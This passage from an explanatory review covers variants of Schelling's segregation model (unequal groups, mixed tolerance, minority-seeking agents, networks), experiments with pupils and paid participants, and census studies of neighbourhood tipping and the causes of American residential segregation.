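Benenson and Hatna draw on Vinković and Kirman, who compared rules for moving to states of matter. If agents move only when they gain, the pattern freezes like a solid once nobody can gain by moving. If they also move between equally good homes, the pattern keeps changing like a liquid, even after everyone is content. Benenson and Hatna argue that only the liquid kind of rule makes sense for cities, where people never stop moving.

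### Unequal groups

Most simulations use two groups of the same size, which either stay mixed or separate. Benenson and Hatna found a third result when one group is smaller. Over a wide range of thresholds, part of the majority ends up living apart while the rest stays mixed with the minority.

For example, suppose a city has 10 minority and 90 majority agents, and everyone wants at least 15 per cent like neighbours. If the two groups are mixed at random, majority agents have about 90 per cent like neighbours and are content, while minority agents have about 10 per cent and are not. The minority agents therefore look for areas with more of their own group. If they gather in half of the city, where they make up 10 of the 50 residents, they have about 20 per cent like neighbours and the 40 majority agents around them have about 80 per cent. Everyone is then content, but the other 50 majority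 agents have no minority neighbours.

If the two halves of the board are treated as districts, the dissimilarity index is 0.56, even though each agent accepts a neighbourhood that is 85 per cent the other group. Only the minority agents were discontent, and no majority agent moved to avoid anyone. With equal groups and the same threshold, a random board would have stayed mixed. A uniform majority area is therefore not proof that its residents are intolerant.

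Benenson and Hatna also cite work by Portugali and colleagues in which two groups separated even though only one cared who its neighbours were. With many groups, the pattern may never settle. Benenson gave his agents several yes-or-no characteristics, so that four characteristics, for example, would make sixteen types. A few uniform groups formed, lasted for a while, then dissolved and were replaced by others.

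### Mixed levels of tolerance

Members of the same group also differ in how many similar neighbours they want. In simulations on a 50 by 50 board, half the agents of each colour wanted at least 3 of their 24 neighbours to share their colour, and the other half wanted at least 20. The demanding agents formed one uniform area for each colour, and the tolerant agents of both colours lived together in a broad mixed area between them.

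Mixed areas form when demanding agents leave the straight edges of uniform areas. Only a little more than half of an agent's neighbours there belong to its own group, which isn't enough for a demanding agent that wants 20 out of 24. It moves further in, and tolerant agents take over the edge. As more of the demanding agents leave, the edge widens into a mixed area whose size is roughly proportional to the share of tolerant agents in the population.

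Strong demands for like neighbours can leave a city less segregated than moderate ones. When the less tolerant half of the agents wanted 12 of their 24 neighbours to be like them, instead of 20, the city divided almost completely by colour, with mixing only along the border. Agents who want half of their neighbours to be like themselves can live at the border, so no mixed area forms between the groups.

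The mixed areas depend on having people at both extremes. They were clearest when some people accepted about one fifth or fewer of their neighbours sharing their colour and others wanted more than two thirds. When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 24 of 24 neighbours, the colours mostly separated, leaving only small mixed patches. If the least demanding half wanted 7 of 24, no mixed area formed, whatever the other half wanted.

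### Agents who want to be in the minority

Muldoon and colleagues tried to make segregation as unlikely as possible. They put 498 agents of three types, 166 of each, on a 35 by 35 board with joined edges. An agent is content only if its own type makes up less than a third of the agents within a certain distance, counting itself. A discontent agent walks up to ten squares in a random direction and checks again.

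The result depends on the distance:

| How far agents see (squares) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Agents never all settle, and small clusters form and dissolve |
| 5 to about 16 | Agents settle, mostly in clusters of their own type, which are larger the further they see |
| About 16 to 24 | Agents settle, and beyond about 20 squares the clusters shrink quickly |
| The whole board | Nobody is ever content, since each type is exactly a third of the population |

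At the peak, the typical cluster had about 33 members.

Agents who want to be in the minority can live in a cluster of their own type because they count people far beyond it, and the rule has no separate condition on their nearest neighbors. A circle of radius 8 contains 197 squares, and a circle of radius 4 contains 49. Even if every agent in the smaller circle belonged to one type, that type could still make up less than a third of the agents in the larger circle.

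The rule allows clusters but doesn't explain why they form. Muldoon and colleagues point out that agents who stand close together see almost the same people. If a square suits an agent of one type, the next square probably suits another agent of that type, so discontented agents of the same type tend to settle near each other. When agents can see the whole board, they see the same people from every square, so no square is better than any other.

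Except at the shortest and longest distances, about a quarter of the runs settled into a dispersed pattern without noticeable segregation instead of forming clusters. When clusters did form, the separation was local, since agents still had a mixed population within the distance they cared about. The agents did not plan this outcome, but it satisfied their preferences, as it does under the threshold rule, because every settled agent had a utility of 1. The result held when agents gave less weight to people further away, unless the weight fell too steeply with distance.

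In *Parable of the Polygons*, the shapes that mixed wanted some of their eight nearest neighbours to be different from them, so they were not satisfied inside a cluster of their own kind. If they had wanted diversity only across a whole part of town, each street could still have been uniform.

Muldoon and colleagues caution that their result limits what the model can explain. If so many different motives lead to segregation, we can infer little about which of them is at work from the fact that a city is segregated. They add that some cities may be well integrated, and that finding one would show that the model leaves out something important.

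### Networks instead of grids

On a board, an agent's neighbours are mostly each other's neighbours too. That is less true of friendships or online contacts, which are better represented as a network that can link any two people. Small changes to the square board seem to matter little. Benenson and Hatna cite a study by Flache and Hegselmann that divided the plane into irregular plots and again found either mixed or segregated patterns.

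The derivation of Zhang's formula for agents who trade places uses only the number of neighbours around each home, not their position. The formula therefore holds on any network where every home has the same number of links, as long as the two traders are not linked to each other. On such a network, a trade that benefits the pair still reduces the number of links between unlike agents, and with little noise the network ends up near the arrangement with the fewest such links.

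How separate the two groups can become depends on the network. A 100 by 100 board with joined edges has 40,000 neighbouring pairs, and if each group occupies one solid band, only 600 of those pairs, or 1.5 per cent, join agents from different groups. If each home is instead linked to eight others chosen at random from the whole city, a standard bound for large random networks implies that at least about a sixth of the links must run between the two groups, however the agents arrange themselves. The average share of like neighbours then cannot exceed about 83 per cent, because no area has a border that agents could move away from. If a network consists of close-knit communities with few links between them, each community can become uniform while leaving very few links between unlike agents.

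This applies only to agents who trade places in pairs and dislike being outnumbered. When agents move alone, the network can change the result in other ways, as it did in the star of blocks and on Pancs and Vriend's ring.

### The effect of each assumption

| Assumption | Change | Effect on segregation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the preference | Smooth response instead of a threshold | Disappears with much noise; reaches the same level sooner with little noise |
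| Noise in choosing | More moves into worse homes | Weakens, and vanishes for smooth agents below about β = 2 in the two-neighbourhood city |
| Liking for mixture | A wide range of mixes equally good, instead of one best mix | Groups stay mixed |
| Search for a home | Nearest homes instead of any in the city | Needs a higher threshold, and sometimes never appears |
| What agents accept | Any improvement instead of only a satisfactory home | Persists at high thresholds |
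| Size of the neighbourhood | More neighbours taken into account | Needs a higher threshold, but produces larger areas |
| Content agents | Move on 1 turn in 100 instead of never | Begins at about 1/5 instead of about 1/3 |
| Group sizes | A small minority instead of equal groups | Part of the majority separates and the rest stays mixed |
| Tolerance | Very tolerant and very demanding agents in each group | Uniform areas form with a mixed area between them |
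| Aim | To be in the minority within a middling distance | Local clusters form in most runs |
| Pattern of links | Random links instead of a board | Cannot become nearly complete |

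## Do people in the agents' position behave like the agents?

A segregated board remains segregated because agents who most prefer an even mix will stay in a uniform neighbourhood when every place they could move to is worse. To test whether people do the same, researchers have put them in the agents' position and given them points or money in place of utility.

### Four games on a shared screen

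*An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues, 2015) reports on games played by 399 pupils aged 16 to 19 in 20 Swedish high-school classes between November 2014 and March 2015. Classes had 13 to 25 pupils. Each pupil used a tablet to move a numbered blue or yellow circle around a six-by-six grid projected at the front of the room. Pupils could move up, down, left or right to the next empty square, jumping over any circles in between, as often as they liked. The researchers introduced the session as a lesson on mathematical modelling and did not mention segregation until the games were over.

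A pupil's score ran from 5 to 100 and depended on the share of neighbours with the same colour, counting the eight surrounding squares. Only the score at the end of a game mattered. There was no money to win, but the pupils knew that everyone's total would appear on the screen. Each class played four games in random order, for up to two minutes each:

- *Same* used Schelling's threshold rule at 50 per cent.
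- *Diverse* gave the most points for an even mix and treated a majority no better than a minority.
- *Same and Diverse* used the asymmetric preference.
- *Same or Different* gave full points for having only like neighbours or only unlike ones.

To get predictions, the researchers simulated each game 1,000 times for every class size. In each of 100,000 periods, the computer drew one agent, which compared its own square with the nearest empty square in each of the four directions and chose the one with the highest payoff.

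The agents separated in the Same game. In the Same and Diverse game they separated almost as much, but their scores were far lower. In the Diverse game they mixed and scored only slightly less than in Same. These predictions match what Pancs and Vriend had found for agents who could see the whole board. The Same or Different game had no typical outcome, because results varied widely from run to run.

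### Where the pupils and the agents parted

The pupils played the Same game much as the agents did. In 17 of the 20 classes they split into a blue group and a yellow group on opposite sides or corners of the grid, and nearly every class finished within 30 seconds. Separation and scores were both slightly higher than in the simulation. In the Diverse game the pupils kept moving for the full two minutes, but they ended up well mixed and with high scores, as predicted.

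In the Same and Diverse game, most of the classes mixed, and their boards looked like those from the Diverse game. The simulated agents had instead formed a front line where a few of them had a good mix, with the rest lined up behind it on their own side. Not every pupil scored well, and those who did badly had mostly strayed into areas with slightly too many of the other colour.

In Same or Different, the pupils separated more than the agents and scored lower. The researchers had expected the classes to see that splitting by colour was the easy solution, and pupils did shout suggestions like "all the yellows up to the top". Four classes tried it, but one or two contrarians spoiled it each time. A lone yellow among blues gets a full score because all its neighbours are unlike it, while every blue beside it loses points. Three classes managed, or nearly managed, the harder solution of alternating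 the colours, and the others found no arrangement that suited everybody.

### Why the pupils never settled

The pupils were trying to score. In the Same game, a pupil with no like neighbours typically moved in less than two seconds, while one with five or more stayed for over 20. But their moves differed from best responses. They moved whenever their score was below the maximum, even if they had no better square to go to. Their moves also did not reliably raise their scores, except in the Same game, so in the other games they seem to have picked a direction more or less at random.

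In the Same and Diverse game, a yellow pupil surrounded by yellows left, whereas a simulated agent would have stayed. The classes mixed in much the same way as the shapes in *Parable of the Polygons* that would not stay in uniform neighbourhoods.

The same restlessness has the opposite effect in the Same game, where a yellow pupil surrounded by yellows already has the maximum score and stops, while one among blues keeps moving until they find other yellows. Pupils also avoided the border between the colours, where a neighbour's move could lower their score, and this probably explains why they separated a little more than the agents.

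Tsvetkova and colleagues then changed the simulation so that an agent moved whenever its score was below the maximum, choosing at random among the nearest empty squares in the four directions. The new predictions matched the pupils better, especially in Same and Diverse and in Same or Different. But the researchers wrote this version after seeing how the pupils behaved, and they did not test it on new classes.

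### How much a classroom can tell us about a city

The small grid cannot explain why the pupils and the agents differed, because the agents played on the same grid. The short games probably don't explain it either, because separation in the Same and Diverse game hardly changed during the two minutes, although pupils with more practice might have learned to stay put.

The researchers were not allowed to pay pupils, but the timing of the moves suggests that the pupils cared about their scores anyway. The researchers expected talking to help pupils agree on a mixed arrangement, but few classes coordinated successfully except in the Same game. Pupils could also have used the game to stand next to their friends, but those who sat side by side in the classroom did not systematically end up side by side on the grid.

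The speed of the game is a more serious problem. A class made 3.8 moves a second on average, so in a class of 20 each pupil moved about once every five seconds. That leaves little time to compare four squares, each with different neighbours. A family looking for a home may compare a handful of places over several months, and because moving is expensive it will often stay in a home that is good enough. In both respects, families resemble the simulated agents more than the pupils did. Tsvetkova and colleagues accept that moving home takes longer and costs more than moving in their games. The Conversation's *This simple experiment shows how easy it is for society to become segregated* compares the pupils to guests at a social gathering who keep changing groups in search of a better mix. Nobody finds the perfect group, so the groups stay more or less random and therefore mixed.

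Tsvetkova and colleagues' main point is that nobody should use segregation models to argue against teaching people the benefits of diversity. Pancs and Vriend had suggested that teaching people to prefer integration might make them worse off, since the city would segregate anyway and most residents would then dislike it. Van de Rijt and colleagues had made a similar point about people who seek diversity but notice small differences in the mix of residents.

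The modellers can fairly reply that their own work predicts what the pupils did. A pupil who leaves every square that scores below the maximum acts almost as if only the best mix had any value. Agents with this "spike" preference stayed mostly mixed on Pancs and Vriend's grid. Moving to a random square also counts as noise in these models. At high noise, Bruch and Mare's agents with threshold preferences segregated, while those with smooth preferences did not. The pupils behaved similarly, separating in the Same game and mixing in the Same and Diverse game.

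The classroom results give no reason to doubt the mathematics, but the pessimistic advice about policy also depends on the assumption that people choose carefully and will settle for a uniform neighbourhood. People in the classroom did neither, and how far the assumption holds for people choosing a home remains open.

### When moving costs money

Two Spanish experiments charged participants for moving but, as in the Same game, rewarded only similarity. In the first, reported in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Schelling Models* (Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2009), eight students stood in a circle wearing alternating red and white scarves. A student earned two euros for ending up with at least one neighbour in the same colour scarf, so nobody was content at the start.

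Four groups took turns, as in Schelling's model, and all four separated completely into a red half and a white half after three moves. In one group, the first student stayed put, correctly expecting the others to solve the problem. Eight more groups decided simultaneously, and within two rounds everyone was content. Six or seven of them had separated completely (the paper gives both figures), and the rest stood in the order two reds, two whites, two reds, two whites.

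The researchers later repeated the simultaneous game with a charge of half a euro per move. In the first round, 24 of the 64 students moved, compared with 48 of 64 when moving was free, but seven of the eight groups still separated completely.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. With four students of each colour, there are only 12 ways to fill the eight places so that everyone has a neighbour of their own colour, and 8 of those are completely separated. Students who reached one of these 12 arrangements at random would separate completely two-thirds of the time, which is not far below the rate in the simultaneous groups.

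In the second experiment, *Strategic Behavior in Schelling Dynamics* (2011), the same four researchers tested whether people look ahead. The circle again had eight people in alternating colours. Each had one turn, in order, to stay or to move to the nearest place beside someone of their own colour. If everyone follows Schelling's rule, the first, fourth and seventh players move and the circle separates completely.

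If moving is costly and every player works out what the later ones will do, only the fourth and eighth players move. When the fourth leaves its place between the third and the fifth, those two become neighbours, and the fourth moves next to the sixth. When the eighth leaves its place between the seventh and the first, those two become neighbours, and the eighth moves next to the second. Everybody now has a like neighbour, and the circle consists of like pairs. The researchers prove that this is the only outcome if all the players reason correctly.

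In an experiment at the University of Granada, 136 people played in 17 circles. Two players drawn by lot from each circle received 50 euros if they had ended up beside someone of their own colour. In some circles, each player had a 5 or 20 euro banknote at their feet and lost it if they moved. In 374 decisions, a player following Schelling's rule would have moved, while one who looked ahead would have stayed. Players stayed in 13 per cent of these cases when moving was free, 34 per cent when it cost 5 euros and 44 per cent when it cost 20. In a computer version in Valencia, the overall share for the two conditions where moving cost money was nearly the same.

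The more players stayed for this reason, the less often the circle separated:

| Players who stayed when looking ahead called for it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 61 | 48 | 25 | 11 |
| Share that separated completely | 67% | 44% | 24% | 0% |

Of the 145 rounds, 47 per cent ended in complete separation and 25 per cent in pairs. In the other 28 per cent, at least one person ended up without a like neighbour. The published version, *Strategic behaviour in Schelling dynamics* (Brañas Garza, Hernández and Sanchis Llopis, 2015), also reports that complete separation became notably rarer as the cost of moving rose.

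Some of the players who stayed may have preferred certain cash to the chance of a prize, without working out anyone else's move. Either way, moving costs reduced separation here partly because the circle started out perfectly alternating, so anyone who stayed put helped keep it mixed. In a city that is already segregated, the same reluctance to move would help keep it segregated.

### Players who control the whole board

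The Spanish players could look ahead, but each controlled only one move. In *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity* (Nicolás Olivé, Prignano and colleagues, 2025), teams of four controlled all the agents, which were equal numbers of red and blue tokens on a 20 by 20 board with a fifth of the squares empty. Each token followed the 50 per cent threshold rule. A team could move any discontented token, but only to a square where it would be content. The team that made every token content with the least segregation won.

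The experiment shows how much of the segregation is due to nobody being in charge, but not whether people behave like agents, since the tokens' preferences were fixed. It compared four teams' finished games, played mostly by academics at a 2023 workshop on social modelling, with 10,000 simulated runs of Schelling's model from each starting board. Average segregation at the end of the simulated runs was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the board, and individual runs varied very little from the average. All four teams finished with every token content and significantly less segregation than the simulated average.

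To work out how the teams had played, Nicolás Olivé and colleagues simulated a planner who picks the best square for each discontented token, giving some weight to low segregation and some to the number of content tokens. The teams' games looked most like those of a planner who cares mainly about low segregation. But the simulated planner got less segregation by giving more weight to keeping tokens content, probably because this set off fewer chains of moves. One team did better than the planner typically did at any weighting, so it had presumably found a strategy that the model lacks, such as planning several moves ahead.

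## Do real cities segregate for this reason?

In 1982 the General Social Survey asked black Americans which neighbourhood they would choose if they could find the housing they wanted. The options ran from all black to mostly white, and 55.3 per cent chose half black and half white. Zhang compared this with 1990 census data for eight metropolitan areas. The share of black residents living in a roughly half-and-half neighbourhood (40 to 60 per cent black) ranged from 2.5 per cent in Buffalo to 6 per cent in Washington.

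Agents who like an even mix best but dislike being outnumbered would produce a gap like this, and so would landlords who turn black tenants away.

### What people want and where they live

Attitudes and cities have both changed since the survey. In 1966, 73 per cent of white Americans told the pollster Gallup that they would move if black people came into their neighbourhood in great numbers. By 1997 the figure was 25 per cent. Easterly (2009) reports these answers in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* and calculates that the dissimilarity index between white and non-white residents fell from 0.75 in 1970 to 0.53 in 2000. Entirely white neighbourhoods have almost disappeared from American cities, according to research reviewed in *Can Ethnic Tolerance Curb Self-Reinforcing School Segregation?* (Sage and Flache, 2021).

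A good deal of separation remains, although the Fair Housing Act has banned discrimination in housing since 1968. In 2000, non-white people made up 28 per cent of the population in Easterly's data, yet 35 per cent of neighbourhoods were less than 10 per cent non-white. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, note that fifteen of the fifty cities with the largest black populations are still highly segregated, including New York, Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia.

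Black and white people also differ in the mix of neighbours they prefer, which affects whether "nobody wanted it" is a fair description. In an early Detroit survey that showed people cards with different mixes of neighbours, black respondents generally preferred an even mix, while white respondents preferred a neighbourhood that was nearly all white (Clark and Fossett, 2008, *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*). *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) cites later surveys, including William Clark's 1991 test of Schelling's model, which suggest that white people like a minority share of around 10 per cent and strongly avoid neighbourhoods above 25 per cent.

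If so, the segregated American city is more like the lopsided party than the wasteful one, because many white residents live in neighborhoods close to what they like and most black residents don't.

### Cities simulated from survey answers

Clark and Fossett used a Los Angeles survey that asked people to fill in the homes around their own with their ideal neighbours. Most respondents wanted some, but not all, of these homes to go to their own group. Sixty per cent of black respondents, 66 per cent of Hispanic, 72 per cent of white and 75 per cent of Asian respondents wanted their own group to have at least three of the eight adjacent homes. These wishes are modest, but no neighbourhood can satisfy them all, because four groups can't each have three of the same eight homes.

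To see how such preferences would affect a city, Clark and Fossett ran SimSeg, a far more detailed program than Schelling's board. Homes vary in quality, with the cheap ones in the centre, and households vary in income. The simulated city had three ethnic groups of almost equal size, one richer than the other two. Each household gave equal weight to the quality of its home, the income of its neighbours and the share of its own group among the 40 nearest homes.

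In Clark and Fossett's simulations, segregation stayed low when households wanted 20 per cent of their neighbours to be from their own group. It rose quickly to a high level when they wanted 40 per cent, and higher targets added little. Segregation rises when the target passes the group's share of the population. With three equal groups, an evenly mixed neighbourhood gives everybody about 33 per cent, which is enough for people who want 20 but not for people who want 40. Segregation was higher still when the groups were unequal in size, as they are in most real cities. Each design was run 500 times.

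A small minority is in this position even if its wishes are mild. Fossett calls this the "paradox of weak minority preferences". Take a city that is 20 per cent black, where white residents will live anywhere and every black resident gets a half-and-half neighbourhood. Those neighbourhoods hold all the black residents and a quarter of the white ones, and the other white residents live in all-white areas. The dissimilarity index is then

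D = ½(|1 − ¼| + |0 − ¾|) = 0.75,

the same as Easterly's figure for white and non-white Americans in 1970. In a city that is 10 per cent black, it would be 0.89.

The paradox explains a high index but not Zhang's gap. All black residents of the imaginary city live in half-and-half neighbourhoods, but hardly any black residents of the eight real areas did. Something else must have kept those neighbourhoods rare, such as white residents' preferences or barriers to black buyers.

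Other simulations with measured preferences give less uniform results. In Bruch and Mare's simulation, a city of agents with the preferences of black Detroit respondents stayed mixed. Sage and Flache describe work by Xie and Zhou, who sorted survey respondents into six types by how many neighbours from other groups they would accept. Simulated cities with all six types were less segregated than those where everyone had the same preference, because tolerant households filled the homes that intolerant ones left.

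Surveys of ideal neighbourhoods also don't measure how much people mind falling short of the ideal. Someone who would choose to have four of their eight neighbours from their own group may be perfectly happy with two, and in the models this tolerance determines whether a city ends up mixed or divided.

### How a neighbourhood tips

Schelling's 1971 article also contains a model that uses a single neighbourhood with fixed borders instead of a board. Everybody sees the same mix of groups, but people differ in the mix they will accept. The least tolerant residents leave first. Their departure changes the mix, so slightly more tolerant residents leave too, and the neighbourhood may *tip* from one group to the other.

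Easterly describes a version in which only white people care about a neighbourhood's racial mix. Each has a minimum white share they will accept. White buyers get the first offer of every home, and non-white buyers take the homes they refuse. When a neighbourhood's white share is *w*, it moves towards F(w), the fraction of white people who would accept that share.

Suppose the lowest acceptable share averages 75 per cent and varies between people in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the white share moves all the way to F(w) in each round, two neighbourhoods that start almost alike develop as follows:

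| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White share, starting at 87% | 87% | 88% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| White share, starting at 85% | 85% | 84% | 82% | 76% | 52% | 1% |

The tipping point is about 86 per cent white. This is well above the 75 per cent that the typical white person would accept, because at 75 per cent only half of white people are willing to live there, too few to fill three-quarters of the homes. The neighbourhood therefore loses nearly all its white residents, even though the typical one would have been content with a quarter of the neighbours non-white.

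Greater differences in people's tolerance can prevent this. Easterly's other example divides white people into three equal groups, who accept neighbourhoods that are at least 30, 60 and 90 per cent white. A neighbourhood that is two-thirds white is then stable, because the two more tolerant groups accept it and the third stays away, and a neighbourhood that is one-third white is also stable.

Card and colleagues add house prices. In their model, white buyers are eventually willing to pay less as the minority share rises. If demand from minority buyers grows, the neighbourhood at first gradually becomes more mixed, and each mix is stable. Past a certain minority share, no mix is stable, and the neighbourhood moves towards having only minority residents. Tipping happens only in this direction, and a neighbourhood below the tipping point can remain mixed.

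### Looking for tipping points in the census

Card and colleagues tested this on American census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in over 100 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. If neighbourhoods tip, white population growth should drop abruptly once the minority share passes some level, so they looked for such a drop in each city. Because a search will find a drop somewhere even in random data, they located the tipping point using two-thirds of a city's tracts and measured the size of the drop in the remaining third.

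| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tipping point (minority share) | 11.9% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Drop in white population growth at that point, in percentage points of the tract's initial population | 12.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |

The drops remained when Card and colleagues allowed for income, unemployment and type of housing. Tipping points were also higher where white residents were more tolerant, as measured by four survey questions, such as whether white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. Other things being equal, the difference in attitudes between Memphis and San Diego was associated with a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego. This is some of the best evidence that preferences affect real neighbourhoods, because Card and colleagues measured attitudes separately from moves.

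This is weaker evidence that whole neighbourhoods empty as they do in the table of rounds. In tracts that were already 20 to 40 per cent minority, well past the average tipping point, the white population grew slightly in the 1970s, grew more in the 1980s and shrank by only 3.5 per cent of the tract's population in the 1990s. Much of the drop at the tipping point occurred because fewer new white households moved in. In a later paper, Card and the same two colleagues found that tracts below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents.

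Easterly used the same census data and concluded that the tipping model largely fails. He fitted a curve to the change in white share between 1970 and 2000 for about 41,000 tracts. A tipping point should appear where the curve crosses from falling white shares to rising ones. Instead, the white share fell most in tracts that had been nearly all white. When he let the curve shift from one metropolitan area to another, only one of the 202 areas, Johnson City in Tennessee, had a tipping point.

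The two results conflict less than they seem to. Easterly checked whether neighbourhoods above the tipping point became whiter, which the model of Card and colleagues doesn't require. The non-white population of these areas nearly tripled over the period, and a tract that starts out almost entirely white has little room for its white share to rise. But Easterly is right that an abrupt change at one point doesn't establish the whole tipping account. The white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in about 10 per cent of tracts. He attributes neighbourhood change mainly to white people moving from central cities to the outer suburbs.

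Davis and colleagues explain the conflict by separating places that the earlier studies had combined. In Chicago in the 1970s, Card and colleagues had found a drop of roughly 30 percentage points at a minority share of only 5.7 per cent. Davis and colleagues mapped the tracts and found that white households in the suburbs were moving into new areas far from minority neighbourhoods, while white residents in the city were leaving, mostly from tracts next to minority areas.

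The same division held across more than 100 metropolitan areas. City tracts far from minority areas, where the bounded model should work best, showed no detectable tipping in the 1970s or 1980s and only a little in the 1990s. Near minority areas the jump averaged about 5 percentage points, although most of the drastic change occurred there. In the 1970s, a large white exit was over six times as likely there as in the suburbs, even though the measured jump was half as large.

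Davis and colleagues conclude that Schelling's checkerboard model describes American cities better than his bounded neighbourhood model. In the checkerboard model, people care about who lives nearby, not only about who lives inside an official boundary. As the model predicts, census data show large clusters of one group, with most change at their edges.

But change at the edges doesn't prove that preferences cause it, because estate agents who offered black buyers homes only beside existing black areas would produce the same pattern. House prices varied little within minority areas but rose with distance from the border within white areas. Davis and colleagues read this as a sign that white households care more than minority households about living among their own group, though better schools or services further from the border could also contribute to the rise in prices.

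### How tipping has changed

Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, estimates that the average tipping point rose from 15 per cent minority in 1970 to about 41 per cent in 2010. He uses data on where people live to estimate how much they value different neighbourhoods, then calculates the minority share at which white residents of each tract would leave fastest. His tipping points therefore come from a model rather than from jumps he observed in the data.

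Blair emphasises the alternatives open to a white household. In a city of two neighbourhoods, one all white and one all minority, a white resident with a strong preference for white neighbours will stay when a few minority families move in, because there is nowhere better to go. Staying is therefore not necessarily a sign of tolerance. In 1970, a metropolitan area's tipping point varied mainly with racial preferences, but by 2010 it varied mainly with how concentrated minority residents were across neighbourhoods, which is Blair's measure of the alternatives. His estimate of racial preferences also captures anything else that varies with a neighbourhood's minority share, such as its schools.

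Schelling acknowledged this limit in a 1969 passage that Blair quotes, writing that there are "no expectations in the model, no speculation, no concerted action" and no restriction on where people can go.

Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) applied the method of Card and colleagues to six cities in the 1930s and from 1970 to 2010, and found that white flight was greatest in the 1970s. White departures have continued since then. In a study of American suburbs, the sociologist Samuel Kye found that 3,252 of 27,891 census tracts lost at least a quarter of their white residents between 2000 and 2010, as Brasuell (2018) reports in *White Flight Hasn't Gone Anywhere*. These figures do not show whether people left because of their neighbours.

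### Discrimination, public policy and income

Until the debates of the 1980s and 1990s, most social scientists attributed American segregation mainly to housing discrimination, chiefly by white people, and with good reason. Clark and Fossett accept that racially restrictive covenants, which barred black buyers from whole areas, forced segregation by severely limiting where people could live. Davis and colleagues include collective action by white residents, government intervention and white flight among the causes, and cite research from 2022 and 2023 showing that housing discrimination continues.

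A policy can also divide a city without mentioning race. Davis and colleagues note that interstate highways may have sped up white households' move to the suburbs. Some white families may have left to avoid being governed by a majority-black city, whoever their immediate neighbours were. Card and colleagues reasoned that if politics or a taste for low-density housing explained the white departures, the drop at the tipping point should appear mainly in central cities. It was about as large outside them, so these motives can't be the whole explanation.

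Income matters because people can live only where they can afford to. Card and colleagues found that tipping points were lower in cities where white residents were richer and higher where black and Hispanic residents were richer, so a rise in everyone's income made little difference. Simulations by Clark and Fossett suggest that income alone separates ethnic groups only modestly. Before the simulated households began to act on their ethnic preferences, cheap housing in the centre separated rich from poor much more than it separated ethnic groups, because each group had both rich and poor members.

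Clark and Fossett point to two facts that discrimination by white people doesn't easily explain. Minority groups live apart from one another as well as from white residents, and well-off black families have formed their own suburbs even as their housing options have grown. Neither fact shows that preferences alone would have been enough to segregate cities. Well-off black families, for example, may choose a black suburb because they expect to be unwelcome elsewhere.

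Preference and discrimination can be hard to separate. A black respondent who asks for half the neighbours to be black may like living among black people, or may fear being the only black family on a hostile street. Clark and Fossett list both motives and note that they lead to the same choices and the same segregation in a simulation. The difference matters to policymakers because reducing hostility would change a preference based on fear.

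A city can also have several causes of segregation at once, each sufficient on its own, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Suppose that preferences alone would give a city a dissimilarity index of 0.70, discrimination alone would also give 0.70, and both together would give 0.75. Adding discrimination to a city with neither cause would raise the index by 0.70, but removing it from a city with both would lower the index by only 0.05. An advocate of either cause could pick the comparison that makes the other look unimportant. Clark and Fossett warn about this and conclude that segregation probably has several causes that work together.

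Laws and covenants could also have divided a city, and mild preferences could then have kept it divided after the laws were gone, just as a segregated board in Schelling's model stays segregated when its agents become more tolerant. In that case, his mechanism would help explain why the segregation persists but not how it began. Segregation that lasted past 1968 therefore doesn't show that discrimination was unimportant before then.

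### What can a simulation establish?

Philosophers distinguish a *how-possibly* explanation, which shows a way something could come about, from a *how-actually* explanation, which identifies how it did. Ravichandran's (2026) thesis, *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, uses Schelling's model as an example of the first kind. The model shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, but it doesn't follow that real cities became segregated that way. Easterly makes the same distinction, calling the model a masterpiece as a demonstration of what could happen but too simple to explain how neighbourhoods actually change.

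The simulations are still useful because they show that mild preferences could produce segregation, so a segregated map alone cannot establish whether residents are strongly prejudiced or have only mild preferences.

Some philosophers and economists think a simple model can tell us more than this. In a 2000 essay, the economist Robert Sugden called such models "credible worlds". On his view, Schelling's checkerboard cities are imaginary but believable, like the world of a realistic novel, and we reason from them to real cities much as we reason from some real cities to others. If mild preferences produce segregation in many believable cities, it becomes more plausible that they do so in Chicago.

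The case that individual preferences segregate real cities is strongest when simulated cities differ in many ways and still segregate. They often do, but Boke and colleagues found that changing how agents search for a home can prevent segregation altogether. The case also depends on what the simulations leave out. A believable simulated city without discriminating landlords supports conclusions about real cities where such landlords are rare, but they were not rare in Chicago in 1950.

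Ravichandran quotes a stricter condition from Michael Weisberg, one of the philosophers who simulated agents that want to be in the minority. The model explains segregation in a real city only if the city's residents follow something like the agents' procedure. Meeting this condition doesn't require a more detailed model. Weisberg and Alkistis Elliott-Graves argue that adding a realistic map and realistic psychology could make matters worse, because nobody could then tell which part of the model produced the segregation. Researchers need to check whether people move when they have too few neighbours like themselves, and whether enough of them do so to matter.

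The studies of real cities partly support the idea that residents' preferences cause segregation. Tipping points are linked to residents' attitudes, which is evidence that preferences influence moves, and change is concentrated at the edges of clusters, as it would be if agents looked at nearby homes. A stronger test would measure preferences in one city, start a simulation from its actual map in, say, 1970, and predict which neighbourhoods would change by 1980. The simulation would have to predict better than one in which landlords and lenders discriminate and residents don't care who their neighbours are. Records of individual households would also help, since a map shows only the net result of thousands of moves made for different reasons.

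The most direct evidence would come from changing one cause while leaving the others alone. If a city enforced its anti-discrimination laws much more strictly and comparable cities didn't, the difference in segregation afterwards would show how much discrimination had mattered there. But this would measure the effect of removing discrimination from a city that is already divided, which may be much smaller than the effect discrimination had in dividing it.

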